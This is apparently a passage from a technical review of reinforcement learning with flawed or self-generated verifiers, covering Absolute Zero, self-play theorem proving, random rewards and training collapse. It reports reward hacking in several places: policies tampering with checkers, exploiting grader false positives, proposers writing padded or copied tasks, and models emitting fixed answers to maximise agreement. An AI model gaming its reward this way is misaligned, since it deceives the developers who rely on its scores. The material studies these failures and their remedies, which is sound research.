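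Li and colleagues tested whether a model exploits a judge's errors more when many problems share the same accepted wrong answer. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems, and for each problem the judge accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the judge's error rate stayed fixed. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were false positives. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but raised it to 16.0% when all 64 shared one. True accuracy in the shared case was 84.0% instead of 97.4%.

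The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is within the experiment's uncertainty, but the share rose by 60 percentage points at the next higher learning rate. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference, which supports the explanation.

Some studies find that training tolerates a judge's errors, and others find that it amplifies them. Part of the explanation is that only some errors reward the same behaviour on many questions. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so no behaviour could rely on them. In Zhang's study the errors were permanent, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is usually useless for another. Policies did learn to tamper with the checker in Countdown-Code, list the labels in the train puzzles and send near-empty responses to a model grader, each of which worked on many questions.

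A model doesn't always learn to exploit an error that the judge makes on every question. The judge used by Egashira and colleagues accepted "let me verify" every time, but the model still came to use the phrase less. The model also has to produce the behaviour often enough, and gain enough from it, before honest work becomes just as rewarding. Li and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis, and the direct evidence for it comes from a network of about 100,000 parameters.

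The results suggest that repairs to the judge are more useful when they target mistakes the model makes on many questions. Two changes to the judge that removed the same number of errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

### What training records cannot reveal

Rising reward doesn't show whether a policy is exploiting its judge. If the judge's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and right falls from 54% to 48%. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that a developer cannot in general detect such exploitation from the training record, even if the record includes every question, response, verdict and update.

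Suppose two developers ask for a program that returns "the top number in a list". The first means the largest number and the second means the last. Both use the two tests from the earlier example, which either program passes. Training proceeds the same way for both because the algorithm receives the same verdicts. A program that returns the last number is a mistake for the first developer and correct for the second. Any alarm that relies only on the record must go off equally often in both cases, so it can't catch the mistake without raising just as many false alarms.

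Moya and colleagues extend the argument from detecting errors to removing them. An adjustment that makes last-number programs less common helps one developer and harms the other. So no adjustment based only on the record, not even a drift penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of right answers.

In practice, a request usually makes clear what the developer wants, and a person who reads the programs may spot the mistake. That person would be relying on knowledge about correctness that isn't in the judge's verdicts. The proof applies only when no such knowledge is available.

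Moya and colleagues propose audits that check whether particular responses the judge accepted are correct. Their method uses the findings to add a correction to the training update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the judge's mistaken rewards, it makes accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely under the current policy. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this even though the audits covered only some responses.

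Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed judge with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect judge once every ten steps mostly prevented the plateaus, but stopping the collapse caused by "python" required using it every other step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

When an audit takes place also affects whether it catches an exploit. In the takeover illustration, checking 100 responses before training would miss the trigger 90% of the time. At time 10, when 5.2% of responses contain the trigger, the same check would miss it less than 1% of the time, and true accuracy would have fallen by only three points.

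## Self-generated tasks checked by a code interpreter

In the language-model experiments so far, people or their programs supplied most of the questions. AlphaGo Zero needed no such supply because it learned by playing Go against itself. The same network plays both sides, so the opponent is about as strong as the learner and the result is rarely predictable. The rules also determine the winner of every finished game, whatever position the players reach.

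A language model that trains on its own questions may write one that makes no sense, has no definite answer, or is far too easy or too hard. The training system therefore has to check the question as well as the answer. Absolute Zero, a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses Python to reject invalid tasks and work out the correct answers. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from the model's own success rate.

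### How Absolute Zero makes a task

A single language model writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. Both roles use the same parameters and are trained together.

Every task is built around a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Suppose the program squares a number and keeps the last digit. For the input 7, the output is 9. The system can hide any one of the three parts:

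- In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the 7 and has to predict the 9.
- In an abduction task, it sees the program and the 9 and has to find an input. Python runs the program on the proposed input, so 3 is as good an answer as 7.
- In an induction task, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python also tests this program on pairs the solver has not seen, so a program that merely lists the visible pairs will usually fail.

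Zhao and colleagues started the process with one trivial example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model used this example to write a first set of tasks. In each later round, the proposer receives a few tasks from the set and an instruction to write a different one.

Python then checks each new program in three ways. The program must run without an error and return something. It must not use certain packages that could interfere with the Python environment, such as `sys` and `shutil`. It must also give the same output when Python runs it twice, because the answer key is useless if the output varies. Running a program twice takes little compute, but it doesn't prove that the output never varies. A program that returned 0 or 1 at random, if it got past the package filter, would pass this test half the time.

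### Rewards for the solver and the proposer

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required layout, and −1 for a response with layout errors. The proposer also earns −1 if its task fails Python's checks. For a valid task, its reward depends on the share s of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

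Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a task and two are correct. Then s is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the proposer earns nothing.

One success in eight would have earned 0.875, so the formula seems to favour tasks that are nearly impossible. Chance works against this, because a very hard task often produces no success at all. If the solver's true probability of success is p, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is

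(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

which is highest, at about 0.65, when p is about 26%. For a task that the solver gets right 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about two cases out of three, and the average reward is only 0.29. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, those tasks become harder, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent became stronger along with it.

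### Results with no human-written tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems not used in training. The scores are averages over the two subjects.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | +13.2 |

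Among the Qwen coding models, the larger ones gained more. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although every training task was about a program. The largest model's score rose by 22.8 points in mathematics and 3.6 in coding.

The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on human-written tasks, which scored 48.6. The comparison is somewhat favorable to Absolute Zero because the score is an average across two subjects, and most of the competitors had trained on only one. Three models trained on mathematics problems scored between 41.6 and 45.8 in that subject, ahead of Absolute Zero's 39.1.

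The competitors also started from different models. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached 46.8 when it started from the same model. On Llama, training on human-written mathematics problems raised the score by 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for Absolute Zero. Self-generated tasks therefore seem to have come close to human-written ones without clearly beating them. This is still impressive, since Open-Reasoner-Zero used 57,000 human-written questions.

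Training the model to write tasks contributed little to its average score. When Zhao and colleagues had the model write tasks but trained it only to solve them, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Restricting it to deduction tasks lowered the average further, to 43.3.

### What the interpreter does not check

Python can verify that a task has an answer and that the solver found it, but not that the task is worth learning. For example, a program could scramble its input through thousands of steps of arithmetic, then return 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. This program would pass all three checks. The solver can't follow the steps, so it guesses and is right half the time. By the formula above, the proposer receives a reward of about 0.5 on average for a task that teaches the solver nothing.

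The solver's reward in this example is exact, but the proposer's is a proxy. The designer wants tasks that improve the solver, while the success rate measures only how hard they are. A proposer that trains long enough on this reward can exploit the difference. Bailey, Wen and colleagues found this with a system that proves theorems in Lean (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026).

The system had 3,323 theorems to prove. For each one still unproved, the proposer wrote a related theorem that was meant to be easier, and the solver made eight attempts at each. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer's basic reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. The proposer earned nothing for theorems that the solver never proved or that were among the easiest 30%.

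With this reward alone, the proposer increasingly produced long theorems whose conclusions were chains of alternatives joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long. To prove "A or B or C", a solver needs to prove only one part. A long chain can therefore hide an easy theorem among irrelevant ones, which may be how the proposer kept the success rate at a level that earned reward.

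The remedy was a third role, the Guide, which scores each proposed theorem for clarity and for relevance to the unproved one. The proposer's reward is the basic reward multiplied by this score. With the Guide, the proposed theorems kept roughly the length and form of the originals. For one unproved theorem about the sides of a triangle, the proposer wrote a version that assumed the sides were in order of size, which is a natural first case to prove.

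Without the Guide, the system produced more theorems that the solver could learn from, but the solver proved fewer of the original ones. By fitting curves to the results, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 65.5% of the original theorems without the Guide and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point advantage is small, given that they treat differences below about 1.1 points with caution. Both versions did clearly better than reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. But when the proposer did not see the unproved theorems and had no Guide, self-play gave no improvement, although it produced plenty of difficult tasks.

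The Guide is a learned judge and has the weaknesses of one. It is a frozen copy of the same prover, lightly trained to give its scores in the right format. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after noting what was wrong with the theorems in a long trial run, so people defined what makes a task worthwhile. But the Guide's mistakes are less dangerous than those of a learned judge that grades answers. If it overrates a useless theorem, the solver wastes some attempts, but Lean still checks whether the solver has proved anything.

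A simpler way to prevent drift is to leave the proposer untrained. This worked better than having no proposer, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, leaving fewer and fewer useful tasks. A trained proposer can also stop receiving useful reward if the solver's attempts at a theorem become too alike. With one training method, the attempts nearly always all succeeded or all failed, so the proposer received almost no reward and self-play did no better than ordinary training.

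Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, suggest another remedy for artificially complex theorems. They link theorems with similar meanings in a network and adjust the proposer to spread its theorems more widely across it.

### Rewarding a task for what it teaches

A more direct remedy is to reward the proposer for how much its tasks help the solver. The obvious way to measure this is to train a copy of the solver on the tasks and test it, but this is expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the benefit from gradients instead. A gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error. The reward is

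r = cos(g, g_ref)

where g is the gradient for a correct solution to the new task and g_ref is the gradient for solutions to a set of reference problems. The cosine is 1 if learning the task would change the parameters in the same direction as learning the reference problems, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with the reference, and a task with gradient (0, 5) has a cosine of 0, so only the first task earns a reward. If the solver succeeds at each task a quarter of the time, Absolute Zero would give each a reward of 0.75.

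The experiment in *CompassPlay* used the tasks and solver training of Absolute Zero, with 32 human-written mathematics problems as the reference. Across three runs with each reward, the new reward improved average accuracy over Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The gain in mathematics is less certain, because the new method's results had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. In a single run without any reward for the proposer, the model scored 48.0% in mathematics, about the same as the 47.7% it scored with Absolute Zero's reward. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that the proposer made only a small contribution.

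The new reward is also a proxy, and the proposer exploited it in Lean. Each reference there was the solver's own proof of a theorem that the proposer could see. A copy of that theorem has nearly the same proof and therefore nearly the same gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were close copies, many differing only in variable names.

*CompassPlay* counters this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of distinct symbols that the two theorems have in common. A theorem that shares nine symbols out of ten with the original keeps a tenth of its reward. With this correction, the method proved as many theorems as the success-rate reward in 40% less computing time, though each was run only once. In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it could not copy them.

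### Answers from agreement and from completed actions

Many questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. R-Zero, another system with a proposer and a solver, treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This self-consistency reward has no outside reference. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give the right answer, 15, the five wrong attempts earn the reward.

Whether agreement helps depends on how good the solver already is. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each attempt is independently right 60% of the time. The majority of nine attempts is then right 73% of the time. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. In both cases the reward pushes the solver towards its most common answer, whereas in Absolute Zero a popular wrong answer earns nothing.

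When an agent operates software, the software's final state can serve as the answer to check against. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer first explores a simulated environment, then carries out a task there and describes what it did. The system saves the final state. The solver starts from the same initial state, sees only the description, and succeeds if its actions lead to a matching final state. The proposer can't set an impossible task, because it has already reached the result.

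The proposer can also save intermediate states as subtasks. A solver that fails the whole task but completes two of four subtasks earns 0.5. This lets training continue on hard tasks, because failed attempts in the same group can still earn different rewards.

The main part of the proposer's reward is

1 − |2s − 1|

which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. With two successes in eight, it is 0.5. The proposer also earns small bonuses for each subtask and for using different types of action. A proposer could farm the first bonus by declaring the same subtask repeatedly, much as the boat in CoastRunners collected targets, so the system gives no credit for subtasks that have the same effect and similar descriptions.

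Liu and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter agent trained with Explorer-Zero, a self-play method, completed 59.67% of the test tasks on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.65%, and the best competing self-play method scored 7.74 points lower than Explorer-Zero.

The saved state records what the proposer did, but the task description may still be ambiguous. If the proposer messages one particular friend and describes the task as "message a friend", a solver that messages a different friend follows the instruction and still fails. A filter rejects descriptions that mention apps or objects the proposer never encountered, but it doesn't catch this kind of ambiguity.

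### Turning a summary into a game

A summary or a story has no final state to compare. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such tasks into a game whose result a program can check. In its method, SpyRL, five players each summarize a document. Four receive the whole text, and the fifth, the spy, receives it with 20% hidden. All five then read the summaries and vote on who the spy is.

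The system chose the spy, so it can check each vote exactly, and a player earns 1 for a correct vote. The writers' reward depends on the votes against them. In a simplified version with both weights set to 1, the spy earns

−(m_spy − m̄)

and each of the other four writers earns

(m_spy − m̄)/4 − (m_j − m̄)

where m_spy is the number of votes for the spy, m_j the number for that writer, and m̄ the average for the four. If the spy receives three votes and two others receive one each, m̄ is 0.5 and the spy earns −2.5. The writers with one vote earn 0.125, and those with none earn 1.125. The rewards add up to zero, as in Go.

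However, only the voters' reward is exact. A writer's reward comes from the opinions of other copies of the model, and the algorithm's description labels it "non-verifiable". The exact reward for voting helps to keep those opinions accurate. When Wang and colleagues stopped training the voters in a mathematical version of the game, accuracy on a standard test reached only 72.3%, compared with 79.5% when both roles kept learning.

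A language model judged the summaries of the trained 8-billion-parameter model better than those of the original in about 75% of comparisons. That judge might share the voters' preferences, so the human evaluation of a 4-billion-parameter model is more convincing. Ten doctoral students ranked its stories above those of the original in 80% to 85% of cases. The benefit depends on the task used in the game, though. The model trained on the mathematical version became worse at creative writing.

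In the same tests, R-Zero hardly changed the quality of summaries and Absolute Zero improved it only moderately. The developers of a competing method made these comparisons, but the result is plausible because neither system trains on anything like a summary.

### Gains under random rewards

A language model can improve even when its rewards don't depend on whether its answers are correct, although reports of these gains usually credit the judge. *Spurious Rewards* describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

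Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the improvement must come from somewhere else. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to the clipping in GRPO, which can strengthen habits that the model already has. Suppose an update may raise the probability of a word by at most 20%. A word with a probability of 1% soon reaches its limit of 1.2%, but a word with a probability of 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping therefore limits random increases for rare words but not for common ones, and the model drifts towards what it would usually write, which raises accuracy if its usual approach to mathematics is good.

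Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems and found that correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards made training unstable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies how such training could lead Qwen2.5 to recall memorized answers. The effect also depends on the model. *Spurious Rewards* reports that random rewards did not help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or OLMo2-7B, and links the difference to how the models reasoned before this training.

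Whatever causes the gains under purely random rewards, it can't be the answer checker. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that replacing the checker in such a run would not change the probability of any course of training. The obvious way to measure the checker's contribution is to subtract the accuracy after training with random rewards from the accuracy with correct ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this leaves 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards.

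Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that even this difference gives the judge too much credit. Part of it comes from the model settling on the answer it already gives most often, which a reward for agreement can achieve without a correct answer to compare with. A further run with that reward makes it possible to separate the two effects:

true − random = (true − majority) + (majority − random)

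Suppose accuracy is 60% after training with random rewards, 68% after rewarding the majority answer and 71% after rewarding correct answers. Rewarding correct answers gives 11 points more than random rewards, but only 3 of those points depend on knowing which answers are right.

The objection could apply to Absolute Zero, whose largest gains were with Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7 on the tests used by Zhao and colleagues, almost exactly what Absolute Zero achieved from the untuned version. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from drawing out abilities the model already had. The main ablations all keep the interpreter's verdicts, so they can't be used to measure how much. The gain of 3.2 points on Llama is harder to explain this way, since random rewards did not help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model.

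## Training collapse and what an outside check prevents

A model that trains on its own outputs may improve for a while and then get worse, sometimes permanently. Researchers call this collapse, though its causes vary. When each new model learns from data the previous one produced, variety and accuracy can shrink with each generation. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can settle on consistent but wrong answers. If a model also writes its own tasks, the training pool can fill with tasks that have no definite answer. These failures differ from the collapses described earlier, in which a policy learned to trigger a judge's false positives.

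### Retraining on a model's own outputs

Shumailov and co-authors (2024) repeatedly trained models on the unfiltered outputs of earlier models, as summarized in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The range of outputs became distorted, and some kinds disappeared.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are of some rare kind, and the next model trains on 100 of its outputs. The sample has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of that kind. Then the next model has no example to learn from, and later generations are unlikely to recover what it lost. Accuracy drifts similarly, because each model adds its own errors to those it inherited and nothing corrects them. Larger samples and mixing in real data both slow the decline.

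### What selection adds

A model often produces more right answers than it can identify. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of characteristic numbers that ordinary software can calculate. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, the one it rated most likely was accurate only 19.2% of the time, but at least one of the 50 was accurate for 60.4% of matrices. A verifier that picks out the accurate candidates provides information that the model lacks.

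Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for an imperfect verifier to be good enough. In their simplified setting, each question has two possible answers, the data are unlimited, and a model labels the questions, getting a share p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. A new model trained on the kept labels learns the correct rule if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

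This is the same as (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means more right labels than wrong ones survive selection. Without selection, φ and ψ are equal and the threshold is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises the threshold to 0.75, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time can still produce useful training data. Above the threshold, the new model learns the opposite of the truth.

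In the eigenvalue task, they trained new transformers on up to 10 million matrices labelled by an older model. Without selection, the new model was worse than the old one despite having 50 times as many examples. Selecting with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model overtook the old one at a threshold of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every accurate answer and roughly 54% of the inaccurate ones. Since the old model was wrong about 80% of the time, the formula would have required a much stricter verifier. The formula may be too pessimistic here because wrong eigenvalues are scattered over many values, whereas wrong answers all agree when only two answers are possible.

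Choosing a verifier is harder for tasks without exact answers. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then trained it on a selection of them. Selecting by overlap with human-written summaries worked best, but this required the human summaries that the verifier was meant to replace. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was hardly better than chance at selecting good summaries from Llama-2's. Llama-2 did improve when it selected the summaries it found most predictable. Feng and colleagues point out that this selection covered many articles outside Llama-2's original training set, so the articles provided new information.

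### Where repeated selection leads

Developers often repeat the cycle of generating, selecting and retraining. Yi and colleagues studied the eventual result of this repetition if the verifier is slightly wrong. They used linear regression, in which a model estimates the numbers in a simple formula from noisy data.

Suppose the quantity to estimate is 10. The model starts with an estimate of 8 and generates values around it with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier's target is 11, and it accepts only values within 2 of that target, from 9 to 13. The accepted values average about 9.5, which becomes the new estimate. The table continues the calculation, assuming unlimited data in every round and the same standard deviation around each estimate.

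| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Values accepted in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 16% |
| 1 | 9.53 | 0.47 | 70% |
| 2 | 10.02 | 0.02 | 84% |
| 3 | 10.30 | 0.30 | 90% |
| 10 | 10.89 | 0.89 | 95% |
| Limit | 11.00 | 1.00 | 95% |

The estimate is almost perfect after two rounds and then gets worse, while the verifier accepts more and more of the values.

Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If θ_k is the estimate after k rounds and θ_c is the verifier's own belief, the expected squared distance between them is at most

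ρ^(2k) · (starting squared distance) + sampling noise

for some ρ below 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, and the estimate then converges to the verifier's belief. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the destination. Retraining therefore makes the model better in the long run only if the verifier's belief is closer to the truth than the model was at the start. Without a verifier, the estimate just accumulates random error.

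Their experiments with images fit this account. A generator that had seen only 500 handwritten digits retrained on its own images for 40 rounds. In each round, a second network kept the most realistic-looking tenth of the images. The best score was 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on 60,000 real digits scored 17.56. The strongest selecting network had trained on all 60,000, so the generator could learn about them indirectly. With weaker selecting networks, the improvement stopped early or reversed. Retraining without selection badly degraded the images. In a test with news summaries, however, the score of a small language model retrained without selection fluctuated around its starting value for 15 rounds.

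An exact verifier has limits too. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a regression in which the verifier knows the truth and accepts any answer within a tolerance δ. A smaller tolerance gives more accurate training data but less of it, which sometimes increases the model's error, particularly when retraining updates only some of its parameters.

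Retraining also works better with some randomness in the answers. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, a strict verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already answers well, and retraining on those improves it little. With more randomness, some answers land closer to the truth than the model's usual answer, and keeping them corrects its error. When retraining updates every parameter and enough answers pass, the squared error inherited from the old model shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/σ)⁴, where δ is the verifier's tolerance, σ is the standard deviation of the added randomness, and δ is smaller than σ. If δ is half of σ, the inherited squared error falls to about a sixteenth. Too much randomness is harmful because fewer answers pass and those that do add more noise.

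The amount of data per round also limits the result. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for training that uses the same number n of accepted samples in every round. With probability at least 1/4, the expected reward stays at least c/√n below the best possible, where c is a constant, no matter how many rounds follow. Quadrupling the data per round would only halve this minimum shortfall. If the amount grows from round to round, the reward can approach its maximum. But this reward is the verifier's own, so a high reward doesn't guarantee a correct model if the verifier is biased.

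### Sixteen answers that agree

The examples so far relied on a verdict from outside the model, but a self-consistency reward, like the one in R-Zero, does not. In one version, the reward for each answer is the fraction of sampled answers that match it.

Suppose ten of 16 answers are 12 and the other six are 15, which is correct. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 10/16, or 0.625, and each correct one gets 6/16, or 0.375. Under GRPO, their advantages are about +0.77 and −1.29, so the update makes the wrong answer more common.

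If this continues until all 16 answers are 12, every answer earns a reward of 1 and the accuracy is 0. The advantages are then all zero, so the question provides no further signal. Switching to the correct answer key wouldn't help with this group, because all 16 answers would earn 0 and the advantages would still be zero. A correct judge can't reward any attempt until one gives a different answer.

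He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that rewarding the majority answer leads to this state under two assumptions. The most common answer must stay the same throughout, and each update must make it more probable. The model then converges on the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is right. Their formula for the best policy after one round shows how fast this could go. If the majority answer has probability p and the drift penalty has strength β, its new probability is

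p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Each real update produces only part of that round's increase.

### Training that rises and then falls

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can work well at first, because that answer is often right. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to agree with the majority of its 32 answers to each question. With each of two training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained with correct answers, and was roughly double its accuracy before this training.

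On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained with correct answers kept improving. The reward for agreement jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, since one fixed answer guarantees perfect agreement on every question. Longer training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

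He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence. They varied the settings widely, but nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. When they rewarded the probability of the whole response, answers became very short, because every extra word lowers that probability. When they rewarded low uncertainty per word, the model often padded its answers with repetitive text.

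He and colleagues also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, its top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training mostly made the model more confident in it. Across seven models, rewards based on the majority answer became almost entirely wrong after 34 to 383 steps. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers, so they suggest a short run of this kind as a test before training that takes much more compute.

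In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 problems or fewer caused no collapse, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon gives the same answer every time it tries a problem in a small set, after which the reward no longer changes it. On a large set, they suggest, new problems keep pushing it towards a single answer for all of them. He and colleagues also found that training on 32 problems improved accuracy on other problems, even though the majority answers to those 32 were almost all wrong. As with random rewards, such an improvement can't come from learning which answers are right.

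Shafayat and colleagues tested several remedies. Setting aside 1% of DAPO with correct answers was enough to show when to stop training. Taking the majority answers once from the original model, instead of updating them during training, made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. This kept the answer key from changing with the policy, although the key was still wrong wherever the original majority was wrong. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably.

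A model's own judgement can work better as a reward than agreement if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. had models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles like those in Countdown-Code. The model seemed to exploit the checking at first, and the accuracy of the rewards dropped around step 200. It then recovered to above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. This suggests that training without an outside check doesn't always lead to collapse, though the runs lasted only about 500 to 600 steps and the puzzles are unusually easy to check.

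### A gate for self-written tasks

When a model writes the tasks it trains on, a data gate can filter which ones enter the training pool. Absolute Zero has both a data gate and a solver reward based on Python's checks, so its results can't show which of the two keeps training stable. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested them separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps on deduction tasks like those in Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts a program's output. The strict gate, like Absolute Zero's, admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format entered the pool, including programs that crashed.

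Pu and colleagues call a reward grounded if it uses the output from running the program. A grounded solver received 1 for matching that output, while a self-consistency solver received the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer again received 1 minus the solver's success rate. Success meant matching the program's real output if the proposer was grounded, or the output it had claimed when writing the task if it was ungrounded.

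They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers. An expression in this language always gives the same whole number for the same input, unless the interpreter rejects it, for example for dividing by zero. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language. The table gives the final accuracy.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Small language |
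|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | grounded | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | grounded | self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | ungrounded | self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | grounded | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | ungrounded | grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | grounded | self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | ungrounded | self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every Python run with the gate improved, and every one without it collapsed. Tests on guessing a program's input and on writing code showed the same pattern. Pu and colleagues did not run the eighth combination, which has the gate on with an ungrounded proposer and a grounded solver.

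### Whether a grounded reward prevents collapse

A reward based on running code should prevent collapse, because a popular wrong answer earns nothing, and in the small language it broadly did. Without the gate, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy, while the self-consistency solvers fell well below it. However, the test had only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The grounded solvers' scores of 0.50 and 0.58 are hard to tell apart from no change, and even the gains with the gate are modest relative to that error.

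In Python, a grounded reward did not prevent collapse. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as how the computer displays decimals or the order in which Python stores data. For example, a program that picks the first word from an unordered set can return a different word each time it runs. The reward then compares the solver's answer with one of several possible outputs, so a sensible prediction may earn nothing.

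Pu and colleagues conclude that such tasks made the grounded reward uninformative. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell below 0.01, since an uninformative reward would normally leave accuracy near 0.14. Some feature of the ungated tasks must have made the policy worse, and the paper doesn't identify it.

The gated runs support the other half of the argument, that a strict gate is enough whatever the reward. Pu and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about what enters the training pool than about how they score it. But their gate is a grounded check, because it runs the code. In the gated run with an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency solver, only the gate used the interpreter. Accuracy still rose to 0.67, even though the solver's answers were never checked against the interpreter's output during training. Rejecting programs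 without a definite output was apparently enough to make the solver's most common answer a useful guide to the right one.

This probably doesn't hold for every set of valid tasks. The problems in DAPO have definite answers, so this kind of gate would remove none of them, yet rewarding agreement on them still led to collapse in both Shafayat's and He's experiments. The gated Python runs may have lasted because the tasks were easier or the training was shorter. Those runs also added few new tasks later on, and training on a small set is less prone to this collapse.

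Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, and none of the seven configurations used them, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.14 depended on the reward. The experiments used a single 4-billion-parameter model, and Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues also tested the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency solver while letting each invalid program through with probability ε. Accuracy at predicting outputs was 0.674 at ε = 0, 0.668 at ε = 0.05 and 0.651 at ε = 0.20, but 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

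The training records showed trouble much earlier. At ε = 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward for agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. An average over a broader set of tests showed the trouble much later. At ε = 0.40, this average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had almost completely lost the skill it was training on.

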